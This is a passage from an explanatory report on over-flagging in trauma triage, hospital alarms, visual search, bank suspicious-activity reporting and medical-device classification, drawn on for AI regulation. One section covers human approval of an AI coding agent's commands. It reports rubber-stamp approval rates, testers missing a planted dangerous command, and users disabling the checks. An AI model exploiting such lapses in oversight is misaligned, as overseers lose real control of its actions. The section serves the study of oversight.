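Researchers can vary one cause at a time in a simulation, but not in real bombings. In *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007), Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong modelled a trauma system in which staff label each casualty critical or non-critical and send the critical ones to a limited number of staffed trauma bays. In the model, critical patients become more likely to die the longer they wait. Over-triage could raise their mortality, lower it or have a mixed effect, depending on what caused it.

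When the researchers added more non-critical casualties, over-triage rose and more of the critical patients died, as Frykberg would expect. When they reduced the number of critical casualties, the lower base rate also raised over-triage, but mortality fell because fewer critical patients were competing for treatment. Over-triage can also rise because staff flag people more readily. They then identify more of the critical patients, but those patients wait behind more people, so mortality could rise or fall. In every scenario, the number of critical patients relative to treatment capacity affected mortality more than over-triage did.

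An earlier model, in *Surgical resource utilization in urban terrorist bombing* (Hirshberg, 1999), simulated a hospital's response using data from 12 bombings in Israel. According to Frykberg, cutting over-triage from 50% to 25% in this model did not improve outcomes. This result is compatible with the 2005 model, even though over-triage clearly lowered the hospital's limit there. If each unnecessary patient always takes the same fraction of a critical patient's place, the 2005 limit would be about 4.3 critical patients an hour at 25% over-triage, compared with 3.8 at 50%. A hospital receiving far fewer critical patients than either limit would gain almost nothing from more accurate triage.

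Armstrong, Hammond, Hirshberg and Frykberg dispute the 2007 simulation in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality? The Evidence Says "Yes"* (2008). They object that the model assumes casualties arrive in an orderly sequence, which almost never happens. They also object that it ties each trauma bay to an operating room, although few critical casualties need surgery, and that it sorts patients with a method meant for the scene rather than for arrival at the hospital.

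These are fair criticisms of the model's numbers. Hirshberg's own 1999 simulation supports the criticism about operating rooms, since its bottlenecks for critical patients were the resuscitation rooms and the CT scanner. But the criticisms do not affect the point about rare critical injuries, which is arithmetic and would hold however casualties arrived.

The two sides are also closer than the titles suggest, since both consider over-triage dangerous mainly when capacity is short. Armstrong and colleagues write that over-triage causes harm once the casualty load exceeds the hospital's ability to give good care. Hupert and colleagues, in a reply printed with the commentary, accept that extra non-critical casualties raised mortality in their model, but say that the size of the effect depends on the number of critical patients per treatment bay.

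### Later events

Armstrong and colleagues added to Frykberg's graph four events from 2001 to 2007, including the Madrid and London bombings and the shooting at Virginia Tech. Critical mortality in these events was lower than the graph's original line would predict. They conclude that over-triage is better tolerated in recent urban disasters, and say the reasons are unclear.

After the London bombings of July 2005, rescuers sent 55 people to hospital as priority cases. Only 20 were critically injured, so over-triage was at least 64%. Three of the 20 died, where Frykberg's line predicts about five. That difference is too small to prove much by itself, but according to a summary of the research in NEJM, the American medical journal, none of the three deaths was judged preventable. If that judgment is right, over-triage did not kill anyone who reached a London hospital that day, even though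 all communications between the scene and the hospital under study failed.

The *Report on the El Paso Mass Casualty Incident Hospital Response* describes a Texas trauma centre that took in victims of a mass shooting. Everyone who arrived with vital signs survived. The hospital used simplified triage, and its staff credit measures including the trauma team's prompt arrival and an immediate expansion of intensive care. We can't tell from one hospital which of these measures mattered, though most of them added capacity.

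Evidence from ordinary emergencies fits the same pattern. *Dispatch accuracy of physician-staffed emergency medical services in trauma care* examined 2,506 trauma incidents in south-east Norway in 2015 that involved ambulances or helicopters with a doctor on board. Over-triage was between 74% and 80%, close to the Beirut figure, but the researchers found only seven incidents in which it deprived another serious case of a doctor. Five of the seven affected a single unit in Oslo, a concentration that a regional average would have hidden.

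None of this later evidence comes from a controlled comparison, and researchers are unlikely to run one in a disaster. A simplified version of Frykberg's claim has nevertheless spread. A 2016 study of emergency responders, *Qualitative Analysis of Surveyed Emergency Responders and the Identified Factors*, mentions in passing that over-triage "has been shown to increase mortality". The evidence supports the narrower claim that over-triage can increase mortality when it takes up capacity that critical patients need.

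### How disaster teams limit the harm

Frykberg recommends a second triage site, where staff re-examine people flagged at the first and admit to the hospital only those who need it. Both sites should be outside the hospital and away from the scene, partly because terrorists often set off a second bomb to kill rescuers.

A second check reduces false alarms but can add misses. Suppose the regulator in the first section runs the 235 flagged AI systems, 45 of them high-risk, through a second check that is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently. About 41 high-risk and 38 low-risk systems would remain flagged, leaving reviewers with 79 files instead of 235. But the number of missed high-risk systems would rise from 5 to 9 or 10. Two real checks would probably make some of the same errors, in which case the second would remove fewer false alarms than in this example.

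Repeatedly reassessing waiting patients can catch serious injuries that triage missed. Disaster teams commonly sort casualties into those who need treatment at once, those who can safely wait, those with minimal injuries, and those the team does not expect to save with the resources it has. The second group, called "delayed", is for patients who need care but do not need the next free surgeon, such as people with open fractures of an arm or leg. *Mass Casualty Trauma Triage* (2019), a paper from the US Department of Health and Human Services, advises staff to keep monitoring this group, because triage can miss life-threatening injuries and stable patients can quickly get worse. Frykberg recommends that doctors re-examine everyone more thoroughly once the flow of new casualties subsides.

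Experts disagree about how much repeated triage is worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues consider a single triage decision unreliable even when an experienced doctor makes it, and rely on later checks to correct the errors. Herring and Herrmann cite Israeli researchers who found that first-round triage seldom misses severe injuries and therefore consider repeating it a waste of scarce staff. These researchers would rather have the best trauma surgeon treat patients than sort them. According to the American paper, hospitals have no accepted criteria for the later rounds, and most mass-casualty triage systems have little support beyond expert consensus.

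Hospitals can also do less for each patient. While casualties are still arriving, Frykberg wants doctors to give only "minimal acceptable care", restrict X-rays and blood tests, and avoid CT scans. Each false alarm then takes fewer resources, and there is less demand for the CT scanner, which was a bottleneck in Hirshberg's simulation.

### Load and capacity in a review office

The same reasoning applies to any body that reviews flagged cases. Suppose an office can examine 100 AI systems a year and receives 80 files, of which 20 concern high-risk systems. Three-quarters of the files are false alarms, but reviewers reach all 20 high-risk systems, and the unnecessary reviews only waste money and cause some delay for providers. If another 100 harmless files arrive, the office can examine only 100 of the 180. If it examines them in random order, it will miss about 9 of the 20 high-risk systems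 that year, even if the reviewers are as attentive as before.

The cost of a false alarm in the break-even formula therefore depends on whether the office is full. Below capacity, it is the cost to the provider and the office. Once the office is full, each further harmless file also displaces about 0.06 of a high-risk one. In the earlier example, a miss costs 20 units and a false alarm costs one. If a system left unexamined for the year counts as a miss, the displacement adds about 1.2 units to the cost of the false alarm, more than doubling it.

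To detect this change, the office needs to compare the number of files arriving each month with the number its reviewers can finish, separately for each kind of expertise. A cap on the percentage of false alarms would not detect it reliably, since that percentage can be high when the office has little work and moderate when it is overwhelmed. As arrivals approach the number reviewers can finish, the office can hire more reviewers, shorten the first examination, or flag fewer of the doubtful systems. It can also make the less worrying systems wait under interim duties, provided that someone looks at them again.

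## Hospital alarms and bank reports: what happens when too much is flagged

A review office can miss high-risk AI systems even when it has time to open every file. Its reviewers may stop looking closely after a long run of harmless cases. Firms may also report nearly everything to protect themselves, which makes the reports almost useless for identifying dangerous systems. Most of the evidence on inattention comes from hospitals and experiments on visual search. The clearest account of defensive reporting is an economic model of banks.

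### Alarms in intensive care

Monitors in intensive care track a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and breathing, and alert staff when a reading leaves its set range. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm for 461 adults in five San Francisco units during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 a day for each bed, or about one every eight minutes.

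Nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. A single patient produced 45% of all the alarms, because the heartbeat was faint in most electrode readings and the software undercounted the beats. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, the false-alarm rate for the other patients would still be about 80%.

Many true alarms needed no response either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Only 12 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, but all 12 were life-threatening. Waiting 30 seconds to sound the alarm would avoid 93% of these alarms but delay the alarm by half a minute in every emergency, which the researchers thought too extreme. Waiting ten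 seconds would avoid 85%.

Drew and colleagues did not measure how staff responded, so their study shows the burden of alarms but not its effect on care. They do describe a patient's death in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators said alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Whether false alarms slow nurses down

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, when a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician present. They compared these times with how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

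| Alarms needing no action, previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses answered more slowly at every step. On the ward, the typical response time barely changed, but the slowest responses, which are the most likely to harm a patient, became much slower.

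Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would a heavy workload, because alarms pile up on one child's monitor while the nurse is busy with another. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. It also counted only the same patient's earlier alarms, so the pattern may reflect what nurses had learned about that patient. A nurse who knows that a child's sensor keeps slipping has good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. Only 12.9% of the intensive-care alarms and 1.0% of the ward alarms needed any action.

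A larger study by the same group covered 38 nurses and 100 children. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 50 of its 11,745 alarms needed action and that the median response took 10.4 minutes. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses reached a patient in 1.2 minutes when the alarm signalled a potentially lethal rhythm, and their response time grew by 15% with each hour of the shift. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to useless alarms may matter more than exposure in the last few hours. Nurses evidently still trusted the most serious alarm, which is a good reason to keep a separate signal for the worst cases and use it sparingly.

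More alarms plausibly cause more fatigue, but nobody has measured the effect well. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally accept this link but lack evidence on its size and have not agreed on how to measure fatigue.

### What hospitals changed

After the San Francisco study, the hospital silenced its alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a disturbance that needs no treatment. The hospital had set this alarm louder than the manufacturer's default, and it sounded 4,361 times in the month of the study. About 95% of those alarms were false. Drew and colleagues expected the change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, which is a safe improvement but only about 1% of the audible total.

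Fitting the settings to each patient could remove far more alarms. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of about 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the hospital's default alarm limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit or muted the rhythm alarm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues found that nurses often left the defaults in place whether or not they suited the patient. They wanted monitors to suggest a new limit after repeated alarms, because busy staff forget to change it themselves.

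Short delays before an alarm sounds also look promising. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. An earlier analysis of stored data, cited by Drew and colleagues, estimated that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could cut alarms by 70%, but it had no data on what happened to patients.

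There is limited evidence that such changes improve responses. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* tested a manual for intensive-care nurses. They responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before the manual was introduced and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting it, and either acting on it or telling a doctor. The increase is a real gain if the manual caused it, but nurses still silenced, ignored or answered late more than half of the alarms.

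### Missing what is rarely there

Reviewers can also miss a dangerous case while looking straight at it. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found it with baggage images, mammograms and driving hazards.

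The cause is less settled. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 adults search for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit and other objects. Misses rose from 10% to 31% as the share of trials with a tool fell from 50% to 2%. A second group could press a key to correct their previous answer, and their misses rose from 4% to 10%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Many searchers had apparently seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explained missed tumours, since a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and their subjects took less than three seconds.

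In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar gap among radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, where about 1% of cases had cancer even with the additions. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. False alarms were somewhat more common in the laboratory, at 27% against 20%, but that difference could be due to chance.

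This is the strongest evidence that rarity affects experts, though the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, such as in the radiologists knowing that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so a lack of effort probably does not explain the extra misses there. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no low-prevalence effect even in novices, possibly because the task was easy. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

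If AI reviewers behave the same way, sending them more files may not catch more dangerous systems. Of the 1,000 systems in the first section, 50 are high-risk. The quick screen misses 5 of these and leaves 235 files to review, 19% of them high-risk. At the miss rates of Fleck and Mitroff's first group, reviewers would miss roughly 5 to 9 of the 45 high-risk systems in that pile, for a total of 10 to 14. If they read all 1,000 files instead, only 5% would be high-risk, and they would miss roughly 10 to 15, which is about the same result for more than four times the work. These rates come from people glancing at pictures, and a reviewer who spends a week on a system may be much less prone to such slips. Whoever does the quick first screening is at greater risk of making them.

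One remedy is to plant cases with known answers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that adding trials with known targets and giving people feedback on them reduced misses. The benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the kind people later had to find, so an AI regulator would have to plant several kinds of dangerous system. Planted cases would also show how many high-risk systems reviewers miss. Evans and colleagues suggested using their method to audit screening services this way.

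### Approving an AI agent's requests

Software developers now face a similar stream of warnings from AI agents. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Its original default mode asked permission before every command and file change, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls "purposefully conservative".

Users approved almost every command. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an early company figure of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, so they were evidently willing to refuse requests that were less frequent and gave them something substantial to judge.

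Anthropic also ran a more direct test, with 1,053 paid testers who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

This is better evidence of inattention than the nurse studies offer, since every tester saw a dangerous request and the correct answer was clear. But the testers had little to lose in a test environment. Part of the decline may also have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth request. Even the early rate is poor, so fatigue within a session cannot be the whole problem.

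Many users had already weakened the default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. A strict default that constantly interrupts people can therefore give less protection than a milder one they leave on.

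Anthropic responded by moving routine decisions to an automated check called auto mode. It introduced auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default for most individual and team plans in August. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving each action. In Anthropic's own tests, the check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

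### Why a bank reports too much

American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, when they think a customer may be laundering money. FinCEN passes the reports on to investigators. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this system and shows how a bank that wants only to avoid fines can make its reports worthless.

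The model follows a single transaction. If the bank pays to monitor it, the bank receives a signal that is either worrying or reassuring but sometimes wrong. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which costs it a little. The government sees whether the bank filed, but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

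Suppose 20 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. It will be worrying for 116 transactions, 18 of them laundering, and reassuring for 884, 2 of them laundering. Suppose also that filing a report costs $100 and that the government has a 1% chance of uncovering laundering that nobody reported.

A transaction with a reassuring signal has a 2 in 884 chance, or 0.23%, of being laundering, and the government would find out 1% of the time. If the fine is $2 million, staying silent costs the bank about $45 on average, less than the $100 cost of filing a report, so it doesn't file. If the fine is $10 million, silence costs about $226 and the bank files. The same reasoning applies to all 884 reassuring transactions, so at the higher fine the bank reports every customer.

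The government then investigates less. In the model, the cost of an investigation rises with the square of the effort, and the optimal effort is proportional to the chance that the transaction is money laundering. The table shows the results for the same 1,000 transactions.

| | Bank reports only worrying transactions | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 116 | 1,000 |
| Share of reported transactions that are laundering | 15.5% | 2% |
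| Chance of uncovering laundering that the bank reported | 69% | 9% |
| Laundering cases uncovered, out of 20 | about 12 | about 2 |

The government would also uncover about two cases if the bank reported nothing. Takáts calls excessive reporting "crying wolf". It can happen even when every bank acts in good faith, because each extra report protects the bank that files it at little expense. Each one also makes all the other reports less useful, but the bank that files it doesn't bear that loss.

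### Lower fines or a charge per report

The obvious remedy is a lower fine, but if the fine is too low, the bank will not monitor its customers. If monitoring costs $10 a transaction, any fine between about $120,000 and $4.4 million leads the bank in the example to monitor every transaction and report only those that look worrying. These amounts are not recommendations, because real fines usually punish failures across many transactions.

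The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government then investigates harder and is more likely to discover what a bank left out, so the same fine deters the bank more. For this reason, Takáts thinks raising fines after the September 2001 attacks was a mistake.

The other remedy is a charge for each report. With the $10 million fine, any charge between about $130 and $15,000 would stop the bank in the example from reporting the reassuring transactions, but the bank would still monitor transactions and report the worrying ones. A charge can work even when reporting costs so little compared with monitoring that any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. The government could return the money to the industry, since the charge only has to make each bank think before filing. Takáts also suggests a safe harbour,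 a period during which a bank with a good reporting record would face no fines.

American evidence from the period fits the model but doesn't prove it. FinCEN's fines for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' yearly filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Prosecutions with money laundering as the most serious charge peaked in 1999 and then declined. But investigators may have had other priorities after 2001, and there is no comparison group.

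In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found, by contrast, that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections by the authorities, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting up to a point and harms it beyond that. The pressure on Italian banks may not have reached that point.

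If an AI law fined providers for failing to notify the regulator of a high-risk system, but never for notifying it needlessly, they would have the same incentive to over-report as the banks. To discourage this, the regulator could charge a fee for each notification or require test results with it. Test results would help reviewers, but providers couldn't recover the expense of producing them, whereas the regulator could refund a fee.

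### How much use investigators make of the reports

American institutions of all kinds filed fewer than 700,000 suspicious activity reports in 2004. They filed 4.7 million in the 2024 fiscal year, or 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* gives 4.8 million for the 2025 fiscal year. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) uses a different count and gives just over 4.1 million for the calendar year, up 8%. Takáts cites an old FinCEN estimate that a report takes half an hour to three hours to complete. At that rate, 4.8 million reports would take 2.4 million to 14.4 million hours.

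FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) attributes about 45% of the filings to just ten filers. An agency worried about excessive reporting could therefore start with those institutions, much as a hospital can start with the few patients whose monitors sound alarms almost constantly.

Figures on use are harder to interpret. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that nearly 80% of investigations by the criminal branch of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, had a main subject linked to suspicious activity reports. That is a share of investigations, so most reports could still go unused. If a hypothetical agency opened 2,500 investigations a year and 80% of them drew on ten reports each, it would use 20,000 reports, or about 0.4% of the 4.8 million.

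A report that nobody uses this year may still help later. Guy Ficco, who heads the tax authority's criminal branch, calls bank filings "essential puzzle pieces" for following money and building cases. An investigator who begins with a name can search old reports for accounts and partners that seemed unimportant when the bank filed the reports. Takáts's model leaves out this later use because the government in the model looks at one transaction once and keeps no archive. Real reports also contain more than a yes or no, so even a bank that filed on everyone would pass on some information.

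Currency transaction reports are good evidence for the archive's value. Banks file one for every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not, and they filed 20.5 million in the 2024 fiscal year. That is too many to treat each as a warning, but the main subject was linked to at least one in 66.8% of IRS criminal investigations. Suspicious activity reports have to serve as warnings as well as records. The IRS leads or takes part in teams in 94 federal court districts that meet regularly to choose which reports to pursue, and every defensive filing makes that harder. Mistaken reports also cast suspicion on innocent people. Takáts mentions one about Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

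In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to reduce unnecessary filings by issuing joint guidance, which JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* describes as meant to move banks' effort towards work that is valuable to law enforcement. JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports* explains that banks no longer have to separately review whether suspicious activity has continued after each report, provided their ordinary monitoring is reasonable.

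In Takáts's model, the guidance works somewhat like a small safe harbour, because it names a situation in which a bank can do less without fear. It adds no charge for needless reports, and banks still have much more to fear from failing to report than from over-reporting. The 4.8 million reports cannot show whether the guidance worked, because they cover a fiscal year that ended in September 2025, before it was issued.

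An AI regulator could keep a register of all systems separate from alerts about dangerous ones. Providers would file a short register entry for every system, which nobody would have to read when it arrives, and send an alert with reasons only for systems they believe may be dangerous. After an incident, investigators could use the register to find other customers of the same product. Adding harmless systems to it would not distract the people who read the alerts.

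## Medical devices and software: a high class by default

Since 1976, American law has put every new kind of medical device in the strictest class until somebody shows that it belongs in a lower one. The rule covers software, including AI that diagnoses disease. The European Union puts nearly all medical software above its lowest class, so the manufacturer needs a certificate from an outside assessor before selling it. A product can move out of the strictest American class fairly quickly if the evidence is good, while the European certificate often takes more than a year.

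### Class III for anything new

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices are subject to general controls, such as rules on labelling and manufacturing quality. Class II devices must also meet special controls written for their type, such as a particular test. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer normally has to provide clinical evidence that its own device is safe and effective.

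When the FDA examines a new device on its merits but lacks information about it, the device belongs in Class III only if it also supports or sustains life, is of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury (FDA, *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process*, 2021). A new kind of bandage would probably belong in a lower class even if nobody had studied it much.

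The automatic rule applies without that examination. A type of device that was not on the market before May 1976 is in Class III unless it is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed device that does not need premarket approval. The manufacturer argues for equivalence in a 510(k) notification, which compares the new device with an existing one, called the predicate. A harmless device without a predicate therefore started in the same class as a new heart valve, while a riskier device with a predicate could avoid Class III.

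The rule has a sensible basis, since the FDA can tell that a device is new long before it knows how dangerous the device is. But getting a device out of Class III was too difficult. Before 1997, the maker of a new low-risk device had to go through premarket approval or petition the FDA to reclassify it.

In 1997, Congress created De Novo classification, an easier way out of the default high class. FDA's *De Novo Classification Process* (2021) explains that Congress wanted to save the agency and industry from spending resources on premarket approval where lighter controls were enough. At first, however, even a manufacturer that knew its device had no predicate had to file a 510(k) notification, wait for the FDA to reject it for lack of a predicate, and then submit a De Novo request within 30 days.

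According to MedDeviceGuide, an industry website, this requirement added months of unnecessary work, and manufacturers rarely used the route in its early years. Morgan Lewis' *Factors to Consider Before Submitting a De Novo Request* (2017) similarly states that both industry and the FDA long considered the route a less desirable option. The requirement had discouraged manufacturers from using the route for 15 years when Congress let them submit De Novo requests directly in 2012.

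The Class III default can place a device two classes too high. RAPS (2018), a news service for regulatory specialists, reported six De Novo decisions. Five created new Class II device types. The sixth put a device for imaging wounds in Class I and exempted later devices of its type from 510(k) notification, with some limits. These cases do not show how many novel devices are low-risk, because manufacturers choose De Novo when they expect to succeed.

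### An AI device that left Class III

IDx-DR, made by the Iowa company IDx, checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It doesn't need a specialist to analyse the photographs. According to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, the software tells the doctor to refer the patient to an eye specialist if it finds more than mild disease, and otherwise recommends another screening in a year.

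The FDA reviewed a trial of 900 patients. Complete results were available for 819, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software flagged 173 of them and missed 25 (12.6%). It wrongly flagged 65 of the other 621 patients (10.5%), so about 27% of the patients it flagged were false alarms.

That miss rate is more than twice the 5% that American trauma surgeons aim for. But retinopathy usually develops over years, and the recommended annual screening gives doctors another chance to find a missed case. The FDA could therefore accept a higher miss rate than would be tolerable for patients who may be bleeding internally.

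According to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001*, the FDA received the De Novo request for IDx-DR on 12 January 2018 and granted it on 11 April, 89 days later, which was unusually fast. The FDA had designated the device a breakthrough device, which gives a company closer contact with reviewers. The law allows 120 days for a De Novo decision, and the agency's current goal is to decide 70% of requests within 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant. None of these periods includes the years a company may need to develop a product and run a trial.

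The decision put retinal diagnostic software in Class II. FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) lists the special controls. A manufacturer must document the algorithm, manage cybersecurity risks and test the software clinically in the conditions where people will use it. It must also train users to take good photographs and check that the training works. Finally, it needs a protocol describing how much the device's technical specifications can change before the change might significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol is especially useful for AI because a company can replace the model inside a product without changing anything a doctor would notice.

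These controls apply to every product of the type. A company with similar software can use IDx-DR as its predicate and file a 510(k) notification. The FDA explains the general effect in an order about a spray that stops internal bleeding: makers of equivalent devices need neither a De Novo request nor premarket approval. The agency's standard fees give a rough idea of the saving, since a De Novo request costs 30% of the premarket approval fee and a 510(k) notification costs 4.5% of it.

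AEYE Health used the new class in November 2022. Innolitics' *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc* describes software that detects the same level of disease in adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. The company had to provide evidence about its own algorithm, including a study showing that novice operators could use the system. But it did not have to persuade the FDA that this kind of software could leave Class III, because IDx had already done so.

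Later applicants also learn what evidence the FDA found convincing. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries* collects the summaries the agency has released since 2010, partly to help manufacturers prepare later notifications.

Some health software needs none of these procedures. In 2016 Congress removed certain functions from the definition of a device, including billing and general wellness advice unrelated to disease. The FDA uses enforcement discretion for other low-risk functions, such as helping patients manage a condition without suggesting specific treatment. This software may legally be a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements against it.

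This policy keeps thousands of trivial products away from reviewers. It also gives manufacturers a reason to describe their apps as wellness products or simple diaries. Because the FDA does not review these apps before sale, it is unlikely to notice when it has classified one too low.

### Europe's Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. The manufacturer of an ordinary Class I product checks its own compliance. Higher classes require a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national authority has approved to assess devices. Under the older rules, most stand-alone medical software was in Class I.

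Rule 11 of the regulation puts software in at least Class IIa if it provides information used for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. All other software, apart from some that monitors the body, falls by default into Class I, the lowest class. But almost all medical software informs some decision about diagnosis or treatment, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz concludes that virtually none of it remains in Class I. The class also matters under the AI Act, which treats medical AI as high-risk if it must be assessed by a notified body.

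Under Rule 11, the class depends on how bad the consequences of a decision could be, not on how often the software is wrong. Excellent test results may help a manufacturer get a certificate sooner, but they cannot move its product into Class I. The manufacturer can do that only by changing the product's intended purpose. In the United States, by contrast, IDx used evidence about its product to obtain a lower class.

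### The wait for a notified body

The most complete figures are in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveyed every notified body. At the end of February 2026 there were 53, up from 39 three years earlier, and 52 of them could assess devices under the Medical Device Regulation. They had received 31,902 applications, refused 989 and issued 18,010 certificates.

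The difference between applications and certificates does not equal the number of applications still pending, because the applications include 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, as well as cases that manufacturers withdrew, and one application can lead to several certificates. The waiting times in the table are more informative. They show how long notified bodies take to issue a new certificate after signing a contract with the manufacturer. The middle column covers certificates for the manufacturer's quality system alone, and the right-hand column covers those that also include an assessment of the product.

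| Time from contract to certificate | Share of bodies: quality system only | Share of bodies: quality system and product |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% | 0% |
| 6–12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13–18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19–24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

Getting a contract takes additional time. In 65% of cases it took less than two months, but in about 6% it took more than six months. The survey covers all kinds of device, so contracts for software may take more or less time.

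A shortage of assessors explains only part of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 bodies reported that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Incomplete files made up 25% of the reasons they gave for refusing applications, and a lack of resources about 6%. The refusals probably understate the shortage, because overloaded bodies may keep applicants waiting instead of refusing them. Still, hiring more assessors would not fix delays caused by incomplete applications.

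The queue may now be shrinking. Between February 2025 and February 2026, total certificates rose by 5,833 and total applications by 4,409, but the comparison is rough because a few bodies changed how they count during that year. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, reports in its *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) that its members had issued 13,953 certificates by the end of 2025. That was 44% more than a year earlier, though the number had doubled in the year before that.

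RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the European Commission in which more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules. Patients lose whatever benefit the withdrawn products provided, and certificate counts don't measure that loss.

### More time for products already on sale

The EU repeatedly postponed the requirement for products already on the market. Brennan (2019) reported in *European Parliament Committee Signs Off on Second Round of MDR, IVDR Corrigenda* that certain Class I devices moving to a higher class, including some software, received an extra four years, until May 2024. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for such products to the end of 2028. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes the extensions to bottlenecks at the notified bodies.

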